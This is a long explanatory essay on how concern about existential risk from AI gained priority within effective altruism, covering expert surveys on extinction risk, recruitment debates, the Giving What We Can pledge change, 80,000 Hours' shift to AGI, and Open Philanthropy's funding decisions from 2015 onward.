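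Even so, the 8% figure is the best evidence that AI researchers' silence did not mean they rejected the concern. Some of the field's leading researchers gave existential catastrophe that average probability when asked privately, a year after Karnofsky's critique.

The press reported the experts' average probability as a share of experts. For example, Sophos' *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015) was based on an average probability of 18%. Every expert could have answered 18%, in which case none of them would have thought a catastrophe likely.

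Etzioni ran his own poll in March 2016. AAAI asked 193 of its fellows, who are senior researchers, a single question about when they thought people would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Eighty (41%) replied, according to *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts. Nobody expected it within 10 years, six expected it in 10 to 25 years, 54 expected it in more than 25 years, and 20 said it would never happen. Etzioni treated 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and reported in MIT Technology Review that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity.

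The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years," which Etzioni had counted as evidence that he was not worried. Dafoe and Russell argued that by the same logic people could ignore climate change. They added that more than half of the most-cited authors in Bostrom's survey had given at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. That majority may have been as few as 15 people, though, and an outcome can be bad without being a catastrophe. Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but said he still disagreed on many of the details.

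The most informative survey of the period, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), covered both timing and danger. In May and June 2016, the survey team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. The invitation did not reveal the topic, and 352 people (21%) replied. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. The median chance given for an extremely good effect was 20%.

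Grace and colleagues also showed some respondents an excerpt from Russell's argument on Edge. Of these, 70% said it described at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought working on it at that time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and only about 8% thought it was more valuable. Most of them therefore accepted that the problem was real but agreed with LeCun that it could wait.

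On a separate question, 48% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and about 12% wanted a lower one. But the question's wording, given in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), counted making existing programs easier to understand as safety research, so a researcher could support that work without fearing extinction.

The forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. On average, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. When asked instead about automating every occupation, which should happen no later, they gave the same chance within 122 years. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander wondered what job could take decades longer to automate than AI research. Given the 77-year gap between the two forecasts, the exact figure of 5% deserves little trust.

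That figure happens to match the one in the earlier comparison between AI research and malaria nets. The result of that comparison depended on how much research could reduce the risk. No survey from the period asked AI researchers to estimate this, and their expertise might not have helped them much. Karnofsky eventually concluded that no existing field had the relevant expertise, because the danger combined technical and social questions that did not belong to any branch of computer science.

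### Expert opinion since 2016

Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading venues, and the median answer had barely changed (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The median was 5% on most versions of the extinction question and 10% on one. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

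*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered one version of the question, which asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Their median estimate was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers.

Only about 15% of the people contacted took part, and critics suspected that worried researchers had been more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who led the survey, answered in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so committed advocates could not have produced the result. But this also makes the 5% less convincing as a forecast, since many of those who gave it had hardly considered the subject. Grace did not consider the answers reliable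 predictions. She thought they were useful mainly because they disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

This survey was still the standard measure in November 2026, when *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* used it to compare experts' answers with those of 241 AI models.

Public statements have changed more than the median. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a sentence beginning "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes in full. Unlike the 2015 signatories, they explicitly endorsed the claim that AI might cause human extinction. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call, signed by Hinton and Bengio, to prohibit developing superintelligence until there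 was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

LeCun remains unconvinced that AI poses a catastrophic risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as below 0.01%, compared with 10–20% for Hinton and 20% for Bengio, though people define "catastrophe" differently. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, so ignorance of the technology is unlikely to explain the difference.

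## Should effective altruism recruit on AI risk?

Some people who thought AI risk was the most important cause did not want newcomers to hear about it first. In his August 2015 reply to Matthews on Slate Star Codex, Alexander wrote that existential risk "isn't the most useful public face for effective altruism" and that everyone, including Yudkowsky, agreed. In a comment that year, quoted in Nirit Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, Yudkowsky wrote that only "sending money to Africa" was immediately comprehensible as good, and that adding AI to the movement's public face was "just shooting yourself in the foot."

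Yudkowsky wanted poverty on the front page because it would attract more people, some of whom would move on to AI. In 2013 he had written that the rest of effective altruism was important only because it raised visibility and eventually got people involved in "the actual plot." Many poverty-focused members also wanted poverty on the front page, but because they thought it mattered most.

### How advocates can put people off

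Sinick was already worried about the public image of existential risk in August 2010, before the movement had a name. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, Sinick (2010) argued that a speaker who lacks credibility can do more harm by speaking than by staying silent. Even if all the speaker's claims are true, listeners who find one absurd can come to dislike the speaker's other causes too, and their friends can then avoid those causes for fear of looking foolish.

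Sinick's main example was Yudkowsky, who had said that if a meteorite hit him, Vassar would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety," and someone else would have the task of recognizing another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one turned up. Sinick, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to interest people in existential risk, but most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible. Sinick concluded that giving to the Singularity Institute probably made a catastrophe more likely, and advised donors to withhold donations until its staff spoke more carefully.

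Shulman thought the Institute had done some damage of this kind but had helped on balance. Vassar, as Sinick understood him, thought that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be much use. This was unfair to them, because someone who cannot check a technical claim has to judge it partly by who is making it, as Karnofsky did for years.

Sinick's evidence came from his own acquaintances, and he did not count the people Yudkowsky's writing had attracted, who included many early effective altruists. In 2014 he added that his concerns had been legitimate but less important than he had thought. He had also made the same mistake himself. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* (October 2010), he admitted that his posts had damaged his credibility with some of the people he hoped to influence.

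He objected to how the Institute talked about AI risk, so a better advocate could answer the objection. Once Bostrom and Russell were making the case, the remaining question was whether the subject itself put people off.

### Four ways to introduce the movement

The movement could lead with poverty, lead with AI, present several causes equally, or split.

Leading with poverty let newcomers concentrate on the less familiar idea that some charities do far more good than others, because almost everyone already agrees that it is good to save a child from malaria. Even an AI advocate who didn't care about malaria could favour this approach if enough people later changed cause. Suppose a talk on malaria nets brings in 20 people and a talk on AI brings in 4, of whom 3 go on to work on AI. If a tenth of the first group eventually switch to AI, the talk on nets produces only 2 such people. If a fifth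 switch, it produces 4 and leaves 16 people giving to nets. Nobody in 2015 had good figures for what share of either group would end up working on AI.

The best argument for leading with AI was honesty. In 2017 the blogger Ozy Brennan complained that people who gave only to MIRI were writing introductions full of poverty examples. An introduction centred on AI would also reach people who cared about the subject but had no particular interest in charity. But it could make the movement look strange. In a 2014 conversation about marketing that Wildeford published, Michael Bitton, who worked on communications, thought people might accept the poverty angle but be put off by other subjects that effective altruists discussed, including artificial general intelligence, cryonics and the suffering of insects.

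Giving several causes equal space was consistent with the movement's claim to have no favourite cause in advance. In 2016, MIRI's Rob Bensinger suggested varying this approach by talking more about subjects between malaria nets and AI, such as biosecurity and macroeconomic policy. But if most of the people running an organization think AI matters far more than anything else, a leaflet with one page on each cause also misleads readers about their views.

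A split would have let each cause keep its own reputation and donors. Alexander opposed expelling people who worried about existential risk, because the same argument would work against the next unpopular group. Matthews, for example, cared a lot about animal welfare, and a critic could just as easily have told him that talking about chickens would scare off people who wanted to help poor families. A split would also have made it awkward for people to change their minds, since they would have had to leave one community and join another.

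### Giving What We Can opens its pledge

In 2014 Giving What We Can had to choose among these options. Its pledge originally covered only fighting poverty in developing countries. Earlier that year the group had widened it to helping people in developing countries "now and in the years to come." In *Should Giving What We Can change its pledge*, Hutchinson (2014) proposed removing the reference to developing countries, so that members would give to whichever organizations could most effectively "improve the lives of others."

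MacAskill and Peter Singer were about to publish books on effective altruism, and Hutchinson wanted to give their readers one concrete action. She feared that separate commitments for separate causes would fragment the movement. She had considered letting another organization run a general pledge, but it would have had to build the community and reputation that Giving What We Can already had. Offering two pledges also seemed unwise, because an earlier second pledge had mostly confused people. Giving What We Can would still evaluate only poverty charities, broadly understood.

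The change made less difference to AI donors than to animal donors. Hutchinson pointed out that the existing pledge covered future people, and a few members were giving to MIRI, which ranked 42nd of 43 listed charities by the amount members had donated. But some potential members objected to promising lifelong support to one cause, since they expected to change their minds.

Gregory Lewis strongly opposed the proposal. He thought Giving What We Can was valuable because nearly all morally serious people agree that helping the very poor is good, while there is less agreement about existential risk or animal welfare. The group therefore attracted people who were not fully convinced by effective altruism, and Lewis thought they helped keep the movement from becoming insular and arrogant. He feared that the group's mission would be "incrementally hollowed out" until poverty was only a façade for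 people who privately thought other causes mattered more.

In the comments on *Should Giving What We Can change its pledge*, a member, AlasdairGives, wrote that he had joined because the group had a narrow purpose and would probably leave if that changed. He thought the change would use the reputation of charities that fight malaria to promote other causes. Another commenter suggested keeping the poverty pledge and adding a separate one for effective altruism as a whole. Members who had answered an earlier consultation were about evenly split on the change.

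Giving What We Can changed the wording of its pledge in early December 2014. Its *2014 Year in Review* reported that membership had grown from 391 to over 800 during the year, but a recruitment drive in December makes it hard to tell how much the new wording contributed. *Highlights from 2015* reported that 223 people joined in December and January. The group's community director counted about 14 new members in those months, or roughly 6%, who planned to give to causes other than poverty. So the new pledge did not immediately shift the group's focus from poverty to AI, or attract many people whom the old wording had kept out.

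Lewis was right that the focus on poverty would not last. Julian Hazell of Giving What We Can told the University of Oxford (2022) that the group had broadened its focus since 2014 to include animal welfare and safeguarding the long-term future. But it still used GiveWell's research, so poverty had become one of several causes rather than the façade Lewis had feared.

### The charge of bait and switch

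While members were discussing the pledge, one commenter remarked that people focused on existential risk commonly saw poverty as a good introduction for newcomers, who would later switch to existential risk. Another thought it disingenuous not to admit this. A third replied that starting with the clearest example was not dishonest. This commenter said that Giving What We Can often explained cost-effectiveness by comparing two ways of fighting HIV, and nobody took this to mean that cost-effectiveness applied only to HIV.

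This defends using poverty as an example, but some uses were less innocent. Weiss-Blatt quotes a 2011 exchange in which a student asked why High Impact Career, the project that became 80,000 Hours, seemed to talk only about "lives saved." A forum user called utilitymonster, whom she describes as influential in the movement, answered that this was exactly right, and that the project should use that language in public and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk."

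Critics later argued that the whole movement had worked this way. Gleiberman (2023) wrote in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* that from the beginning effective altruists had spoken about poverty to the public and new recruits while the core community focused on AI and existential risk. Salon (2022) warned readers to be cautious about how MacAskill and his colleagues presented their views, because the community put so much into marketing. Weiss-Blatt accused the founders of planning from the first day to mislead donors.

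The introductory material did emphasize poverty. Weiss-Blatt writes that the Centre for Effective Altruism's early publicity relied on MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* (2015), his column for the news site Quartz, and Singer's book and TED talk, which together drew in a broad base of people interested in poverty. Jan Kulveit, who became an effective altruist in 2016, recalled that the public material then was mostly about poverty, with notes on AI in much less prominent places. At a conference in Oxford, he found that the core members mostly considered the far future more promising. He was happy with their priorities but uneasy about the discrepancy, which reminded him, "with some exaggeration," of a conspiracy or a church.

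MIRI wrote its own profile for a 2014 book on effective altruism, so not every introduction left AI out. The stronger claim about the founders is also hard to reconcile with how much of their income Ord and MacAskill were giving away, or with Karnofsky's public advice against funding the Singularity Institute. MacAskill did write in 2012 that existential risk would dwarf global poverty if one took the arguments seriously, but he wrote this on a public forum and added that saving a life in a poor country was still good.

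That openness was little help to someone who had read only *Doing Good Better*. Whether a newcomer has been misled depends on what they would have done with more information. Someone who comes for malaria nets, hears the case for AI and accepts it has no complaint, but someone who would never have joined if they had known what the leaders believed does, even if every sentence in the introduction was true. In 2020 the community organizer Sam Hilton described feeling that his careers adviser at 80,000 Hours had a hidden agenda to push him towards AI.

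Some organizers tried to prevent this. A 2019 guide from EA Hub, a website for the movement's local groups, acknowledged that many leaders cared most about the long-term future and building the community. It warned that someone who came for evidence-based poverty programs might feel misled at an event about highly speculative research. It advised mentioning a wide range of causes even when spending most of a conversation on one. This is a modest remedy, because a list of causes does not tell newcomers which ones the movement's leaders put first.

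Surveys show that committed members have different priorities from newcomers, but not why. In a 2024 survey of effective altruists, 47% of the most engaged gave top priority only to long-term causes, and 13% only to near-term ones. Among the less engaged, the figures were 26% and 31%. People may change their minds as they learn more, as advocates of leading with poverty expected, or those who prioritize poverty may gradually leave, as Lewis had feared.

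### What attracts people, and which people

Early arguments about presentation relied heavily on guesses about what ordinary people would find strange. Rethink Priorities, a research group that Wildeford co-founded, later tested messages on educated members of the public. Concern for the long-term future and concern about existential risk got similarly good reactions, while AI risk did not do especially well. This somewhat supports Alexander's advice about AI, but lends less support to the idea that existential risk in general puts people off.

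In *Long-termism vs existential risk*, Alexander considered the related question of which of those two ideas to emphasize. Someone he had quoted replied that advocates should promote several ideas they actually believed and build on the ones that caught on. Another reader thought that most people are less open to unfamiliar ideas than effective altruists are, so any future they are asked to protect should sound familiar to them.

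Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns centred on existential risk had not produced sustained public action. They suggested this was because people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp, and see little in a story about extinction that connects with their own lives. But a movement looking for a few hundred researchers and large donors can still recruit them with a message that most people ignore. The Centre for Effective Altruism wrote in 2018 that bringing a few people all the way to its core mattered more than moving everyone one step closer.

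AI has also become a much less strange subject. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The article argues that safety advocates should take worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance seriously instead of fearing that these will draw attention away from extinction. Someone who dislikes AI because it threatens their job may still not want to donate to alignment research. But an organizer today can mention AI to a stranger without explaining why anyone would worry about it, and the need for that explanation was a large part of why AI was a poor introduction to effective altruism in 2015.

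### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

On 20 March 2025, Niel Bowerman (2025) announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that 80,000 Hours would concentrate on helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in most kinds of intellectual work. 80,000 Hours (2025) said that it had ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 and now thought AGI by 2030 was plausible. It planned to keep its older articles online and still list some jobs in other fields, but do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI.

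This largely ended the mismatch Kulveit had noticed, at least at 80,000 Hours, whose website now showed what its staff believed. A staff member said in reply to a critic that they had been struggling with a website that did not reflect how urgent they thought AI was.

The critic, who posted as Rocky, found the new direction valuable and was not sceptical about AI, but objected to giving up a broad careers service that had built trust over thirteen years. Rocky wanted 80,000 Hours to launch the AI work under another name. Rocky argued that even if AGI was five years away, the world would need experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics who did not share that forecast, and that a service devoted to AI might never reach them. The staff member replied that a separate site was still possible, but that the main question was how to use the people and resources 80,000 Hours already had. The staff member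 admitted that losing some of the organisation's traditional audience might even reduce its impact on AI.

Rocky made much the same argument for 80,000 Hours that Lewis had made for Giving What We Can. Both thought a trusted name with wide appeal was worth protecting, including for people who cared more about something else. The case was stronger in 2025, because newer and smaller groups could not quickly replace what 80,000 Hours had built. But its staff thought they had only a few years to influence AGI. If they were right, a reputation whose benefits would come over decades was worth less.

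Other readers worried about what would happen if the forecast was wrong. The commenter untanglerfish asked 80,000 Hours to promise to return to a broader focus if AI investment or progress fell below a stated level by 2030. In its announcement, 80,000 Hours had said only that staff would work out which signs should make them reconsider. Someone else complained that 80,000 Hours was in effect declaring the search for the best cause finished. Arden Koehler, replying for the organization, said that people trying to do good have always had to choose some intermediate goal.

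Some people wanted the whole movement to go in a similar direction. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* proposed that effective altruists help work out what society and its institutions should look like once AGI exists, in addition to working on AI safety and pandemic prevention. The essay described the movement as intellectually adrift and suggested that this project could restore its sense of purpose. The project would give people without technical training more to do, but it offers little to those who joined to fund malaria nets.

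A former researcher at Giving What We Can had doubted the turn to AI, partly because it might alienate people, but wrote in 2026 that AI's rapid progress had shown much of that doubt to be mistaken. The progress supports the staff's view that AI was urgent, but it is less relevant to Rocky's proposal, which would have let them work on AI just as urgently under a different name.

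## Why AI prioritization largely prevailed

When 80,000 Hours turned to AI in 2025, Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, had already treated AI risk as a priority for nine years. Open Philanthropy gave away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It deliberately left much of the choice of causes to a few senior people, including Karnofsky, so his change of mind could redirect a great deal of money.

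### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Tool AI mattered more to Karnofsky's 2012 position than his critique made clear. According to his account for Open Philanthropy, his best guess was that the experts' unpublished counterarguments concerned the difference between tools and agents. Friends in technical fields often found the idea of tool AI intuitive, and none of the Institute's supporters had given him a good reason to expect agents. Tool AI therefore seemed both to answer the Institute and to explain why so few experts supported it.

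He could test this guess by finding out what the experts thought. From 2013 onwards, what he heard from friends in San Francisco began to make him doubt it. In January 2014, his team began a "shallow investigation", a brief first look at a possible cause. That June he wrote that they were trying to learn whether so few people worked on AI risk because they had good reason to wait or because they were neglecting something useful, and he guessed the latter.

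Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought its message was very similar to what MIRI had been saying for years without much success. He thought Bostrom put it more clearly and carefully, but he would still have predicted that AI researchers would ignore the book or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Russell agreed with its central concern. Karnofsky's friends also told him that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues. This was strong evidence against his theory, because researchers could hardly have had a considered reply to arguments they had never heard.

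His team paused its investigation when it learned of the Puerto Rico conference, and sent representatives. Their reports convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. He did not read the open letter that followed as an endorsement of Bostrom. The guests were probably more sympathetic than most researchers, since they had accepted an invitation from an institute that worried about such risks. Even if no expert had a rebuttal, that only removed a reason to dismiss the argument and did not show that it was correct.

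Meanwhile, deep learning had weakened the tool argument. Karnofsky had always accepted that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that programmers might be unable to see how an advanced system reached its answers, but he had thought both unlikely. Reinforcement learning now looked like a quicker way to build a good agent than a good tool, and neither it nor deep learning was very transparent. He still saw some potential in tool AI but thought it more likely to be infeasible.

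In early 2016, Open Philanthropy looked for critics among AI researchers it did not already know well. Karnofsky reports that it asked for 35 conversations and had held 25 by May. A couple of the researchers were highly sceptical, fewer than he had expected, and most had not spent much time on the question. But a few prominent people he thought might be very sceptical declined to talk. Two strong sceptics out of 25 would be 8%, but the share would rise to about a third of the 35 if all ten people who had not yet talked were also strong sceptics.

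### Trusting the community and its reasoning

Karnofsky also came to think much better of the people who had first told him about AI risk. In the early years he enjoyed their habit of spelling out every step of an argument, but he suspected that his enjoyment was a weakness. When he tried their arguments on friends, the usual reaction was that they "seem crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly." He decided to learn from people with impressive achievements instead.

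If that had been the right approach, he later reasoned, learning more should have moved him towards conventional wisdom, but it moved him towards the effective altruists instead. He found that successful people were often too busy to think about unfamiliar questions, or had habits of thought that suited only their own work. A leading machine learning researcher, for example, might never have had time to consider where the technology could lead in the long run.

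AI risk was one of the main reasons Holden Karnofsky came to respect effective altruists more. He had once considered their concern about it a strange obsession, but now thought they had recognized its importance early. Open Philanthropy's own search for causes had also led it to farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness, which effective altruists already favoured. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both groups used much the same criteria and talked to each other regularly.

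Karnofsky acknowledged that his changes of mind had reinforced one another. Coming to believe in AI risk made him trust the community, which made him more inclined to believe its arguments about AI. Treating these as two separate reasons partly counts the same evidence twice. He also shared a house with Beckstead, who by then worked for Open Philanthropy. He considered his changing social circle a minor influence, but in his May 2016 post he listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

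Karnofsky also changed his more general views on feedback loops. When he started GiveWell, he thought nobody's reasoning could be trusted very far on its own. In his view, people achieved things by trying something, seeing how it went and adjusting, or by competing with others until the best idea won. Work on AI risk seemed to him an extreme example of reasoning without any such check, and Kaufman and Wildeford disliked it for the same reason.

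He then started reading history. One of Open Philanthropy's first projects was to review 100 claimed successes of philanthropy, and many had gone roughly as the donors planned, with less feedback along the way than he would have expected. Bell Labs and the US defence research agency DARPA had produced great advances by aiming at distant results, although they faced little competition. In the decades around 1800, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham had reasoned from simple principles that slavery should end, women should have equal rights and homosexual acts should not be crimes.

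People remember successes more than failures, so such examples do not show how often similar attempts worked. The 100 gifts would represent a 10% success rate if there were 1,000 similar attempts, but only 0.1% if there were 100,000. Karnofsky had considered this objection and replied that many of the successes came from a few of the biggest foundations, so they were unlikely to be lucky results from an enormous number of attempts. This is a reasonable answer for philanthropy, but it does not help with Bentham, since readers today are much less likely to come across the reformers of his time who reasoned just as simply and were wrong.

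Karnofsky kept much of his old view. He still thought that effective altruists paid too little attention to feedback, and that people with little time to investigate could very reasonably give to GiveWell's top charities. He rejected the claim that nobody who cares about future generations could rationally give to them. He also did not think he had been foolish in 2012. As he remembered it, people had pointed out possible fallacies in his reasoning at the time, but he changed his mind gradually, mainly because of new observations.

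### What Open Philanthropy did about it

Open Philanthropy's first large step was to add to Musk's funding for the Future of Life Institute's research grants. It reported that nearly 300 teams applied for about $6 million and that Amodei helped review the first round. It decided that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded and contributed $1,186,000, partly because it feared that rejection would discourage talented people from entering the field. Musk's gift had to be spent at $2 million a year for three years, and the contribution also let the institute fund shorter projects without leaving part of that gift unused.

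When Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in May 2016, it mainly committed its senior staff's time, which was scarcer than its money. Few projects were ready to fund. It called its approach hits-based giving, meaning it accepted many failures in the hope of a few enormous successes. Karnofsky wrote that the stakes in AI more than made up for its having only a 10% chance of mattering within 20 years. This departed less from his 2011 essay than it may seem, because the essay had objected to rough guesses and tiny probabilities, and he had spent months checking the 10% estimate. He remained worried about doing harm, especially by attracting publicity that might lead governments to regulate AI too early.

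Open Philanthropy gave the largest of the new grants, $5,555,550 over five years, to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell was setting up at Berkeley. The grant was announced on 29 August (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016). It averaged about $1.1 million a year, less than the $1.5 million to $2 million Russell thought he could spend in the first year. Open Philanthropy hoped that a center at a major university would make AI safety a normal part of computer science. It estimated a 50% chance that within two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

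The grant to MIRI was much harder to justify. Open Philanthropy explained it at length because donors had found MIRI difficult to assess. MIRI submitted five results it considered among its best recent work. Four technical advisers, including Amodei and Christiano, reviewed the four written papers, as did seven professors and a graduate student from outside the organization. One staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research program.

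The reviewers mostly found the work difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the whole output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, the scenario that had made Karnofsky consider the cause urgent. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would have too little time for discussion. If MIRI was right, the bad reviews were only weak evidence against it, but it also had little chance of proving its worth to an outsider.

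Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. It wanted to recognize that MIRI had described the danger in detail when almost nobody else did, and to keep an unusually pessimistic group in the field. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Some of the money compensated MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review. Much as Sinick had complained earlier, Open Philanthropy believed MIRI's manner had made some mainstream researchers dismiss the problem or avoid it for fear of being associated with MIRI.

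Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* dates the award to August 2016, a little over four years after Karnofsky had advised donors not to fund the organization. Open Philanthropy reports that it renewed its support in October 2017 with $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, not far below the amount it had refused to give.

It made at least two smaller grants in 2016. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — General Support* lists one of $100,000, and Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)* (2017) lists one of $32,000 to the group, which studies AI forecasts.

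| Year | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, for research grants | $1,186,000 |
| 2016 | Future of Life Institute, general support | $100,000 |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $5,555,550 over five years |
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | $32,000 |

The four grants from 2016 total about $6.2 million, 90% of which went to Berkeley. A year earlier, Open Philanthropy had given GiveDirectly $25 million in a single grant. By the end of 2016, the leaders of the movement's main funder had come to prioritize AI risk and had spent much of their time on it, but it still received far less money than global poverty.

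### Money, staff, careers and priorities since then

Global health still received more money than AI safety in 2025, though the gap was closing quickly. GiveWell committed $418 million in grants that year, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. That was more than double the $168 million it committed in 2024.

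GiveWell's total commitments and Coefficient Giving's AI commitments may be about equal for 2026. GiveWell had committed over $400 million by the middle of the year and thought its total might approach or exceed $1 billion. Coefficient Giving was on track to commit more than $1 billion to AI, including $352 million in August. One of its AI grants, $160 million for a new research organization called Resolution, was almost 29 times as large as the grant that launched Russell's center.

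These totals do not cover everything spent on either cause. GiveWell's includes money from Coefficient Giving and many other donors, while the AI total leaves out other funders and AI companies' own spending on safety. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, which tries to cover more of the movement's giving, roughly estimates that half of the money goes to global health and 30% to reducing global catastrophic risks, up from 20% in 2024. The second category includes pandemics as well as AI.

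Funding for both causes has grown since the dispute began. GiveWell's 2025 grants were nearly 130 times the $3.25 million that individuals gave to its top charities in 2011. Coefficient Giving's 2025 commitments to AI were about 700 times what the Singularity Institute spent annually around 2011, which was about $500,000. Kaufman was therefore right that AI could gain support without poverty charities shrinking. But a large funder still has to choose how to divide its money between causes. Coefficient Giving expected GiveWell's recommendations to receive only a little over 10% of its 2026 giving, before it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July of that year.

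AI has gone further in attracting people, though nobody has counted careers by cause. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made a $250,000 grant to a student project that became MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that the program's first group had five fellows. MATS now runs several groups a year of around 100 people each, and reports that over 80% of its former participants work full-time on AI safety and security. On university campuses, AI safety groups have often displaced effective altruism groups, according to *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, and some people in AI safety think effective altruism can fade away. But global health has also been hiring, and GiveWell's research team grew from 38 to 79 people in two years.

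Stated priorities differ across the movement. In the 2015 survey, poverty ranked first and AI fifth, while 80,000 Hours has ranked AI first since 2016. In the 2024 survey, the most engaged members strongly preferred long-term causes, but less engaged members still leaned slightly towards near-term ones. AI has therefore prevailed most clearly among leaders and committed members. Its priority is least clear in the movement's funding.

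### Rival explanations

The simplest explanation is that advocates of AI risk had the better arguments. If so, sceptics who studied the question should have changed their minds, and several did, including Karnofsky and Wildeford. But this does not explain the timing well, because Karnofsky thought Bostrom's argument was largely the one MIRI had been making for years. He was convinced only once he saw that nobody had a good answer to it. The written record is also biased, since people who looked into AI risk and lost interest had less reason to publish a long account of it.

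Endorsements explain the timing better. If they drove the change, it should have come abruptly around 2014 and 2015, when Russell and other researchers began to speak up, and that is when Karnofsky changed his mind. He called his new view of the experts the most important factor. He wrote this in 2016 and may have tidied up his reasons in hindsight, but he was already asking the same question in June 2014, before *Superintelligence* appeared. Endorsements cannot explain why people such as Ord and Beckstead took existential risk seriously years earlier, when hardly any AI researcher did.

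Open Philanthropy made AI a priority less than a year after members had ranked it fifth. In that sense, money moved before most members did, as it would have if a few large donors decided the outcome. Open Philanthropy's grants then created jobs and training programs, which gave people a practical reason to choose AI over other causes. Without Moskovitz's fortune, Karnofsky's change of mind would have mattered much less. But the same fortune also paid for bed nets, so the donors' wealth does not explain why they chose AI. Moskovitz and Tuna relied heavily on their staff's judgement, so the explanation depends largely on what persuaded the staff.

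Self-selection could have raised the share of members who prioritized AI without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a movement starts with 800 members who prioritize global poverty and 200 who prioritize AI. Each year a fifth of the first group and a twentieth of the second leave, and nobody joins or switches groups. After five years, 262 members of the first group and 155 of the second remain, so AI's share has risen from 20% to 37%. Researchers would have to follow the same people for years to separate this effect from persuasion. The evidence that it happened is mostly anecdotes about people drifting away.

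The evidence of selection is better among leaders. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI, had worked at Bostrom's institute and been a research associate at MIRI. Beckstead also came from Bostrom's institute, and Muehlhauser joined after running MIRI. Hiring people who know a subject is normal, but few people knew this one without already believing it was important. These appointments made Open Philanthropy less likely to change its mind again. They also make later agreement among its staff weak evidence that the original decision was right.

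Gleiberman's explanation differs most from the others. She argues that the founders had put AI and existential risk first from the beginning and used poverty to attract the public. If so, leaders' private beliefs should have stayed much the same while their public statements came to match them. She spent four years following the movement online and drew on 4,836 texts by its members and organizations. She did not interview members, because she expected them to be less candid with her than they were with one another.

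Her evidence about Oxford is substantial. Ord was working with Bostrom by 2004, and he was a researcher at Bostrom's institute when he had the idea for Giving What We Can in 2007. Bostrom helped make its first logo. In 2011 Beckstead won an essay contest at the same institute with part of his thesis on existential risk, while telling the press about his efforts to end poverty. In 2012 MacAskill wrote approvingly that newcomers often began with poverty or animals and were later convinced by the case for existential risk. This makes it hard to argue that the founders discovered the cause only after years of comparing charities.

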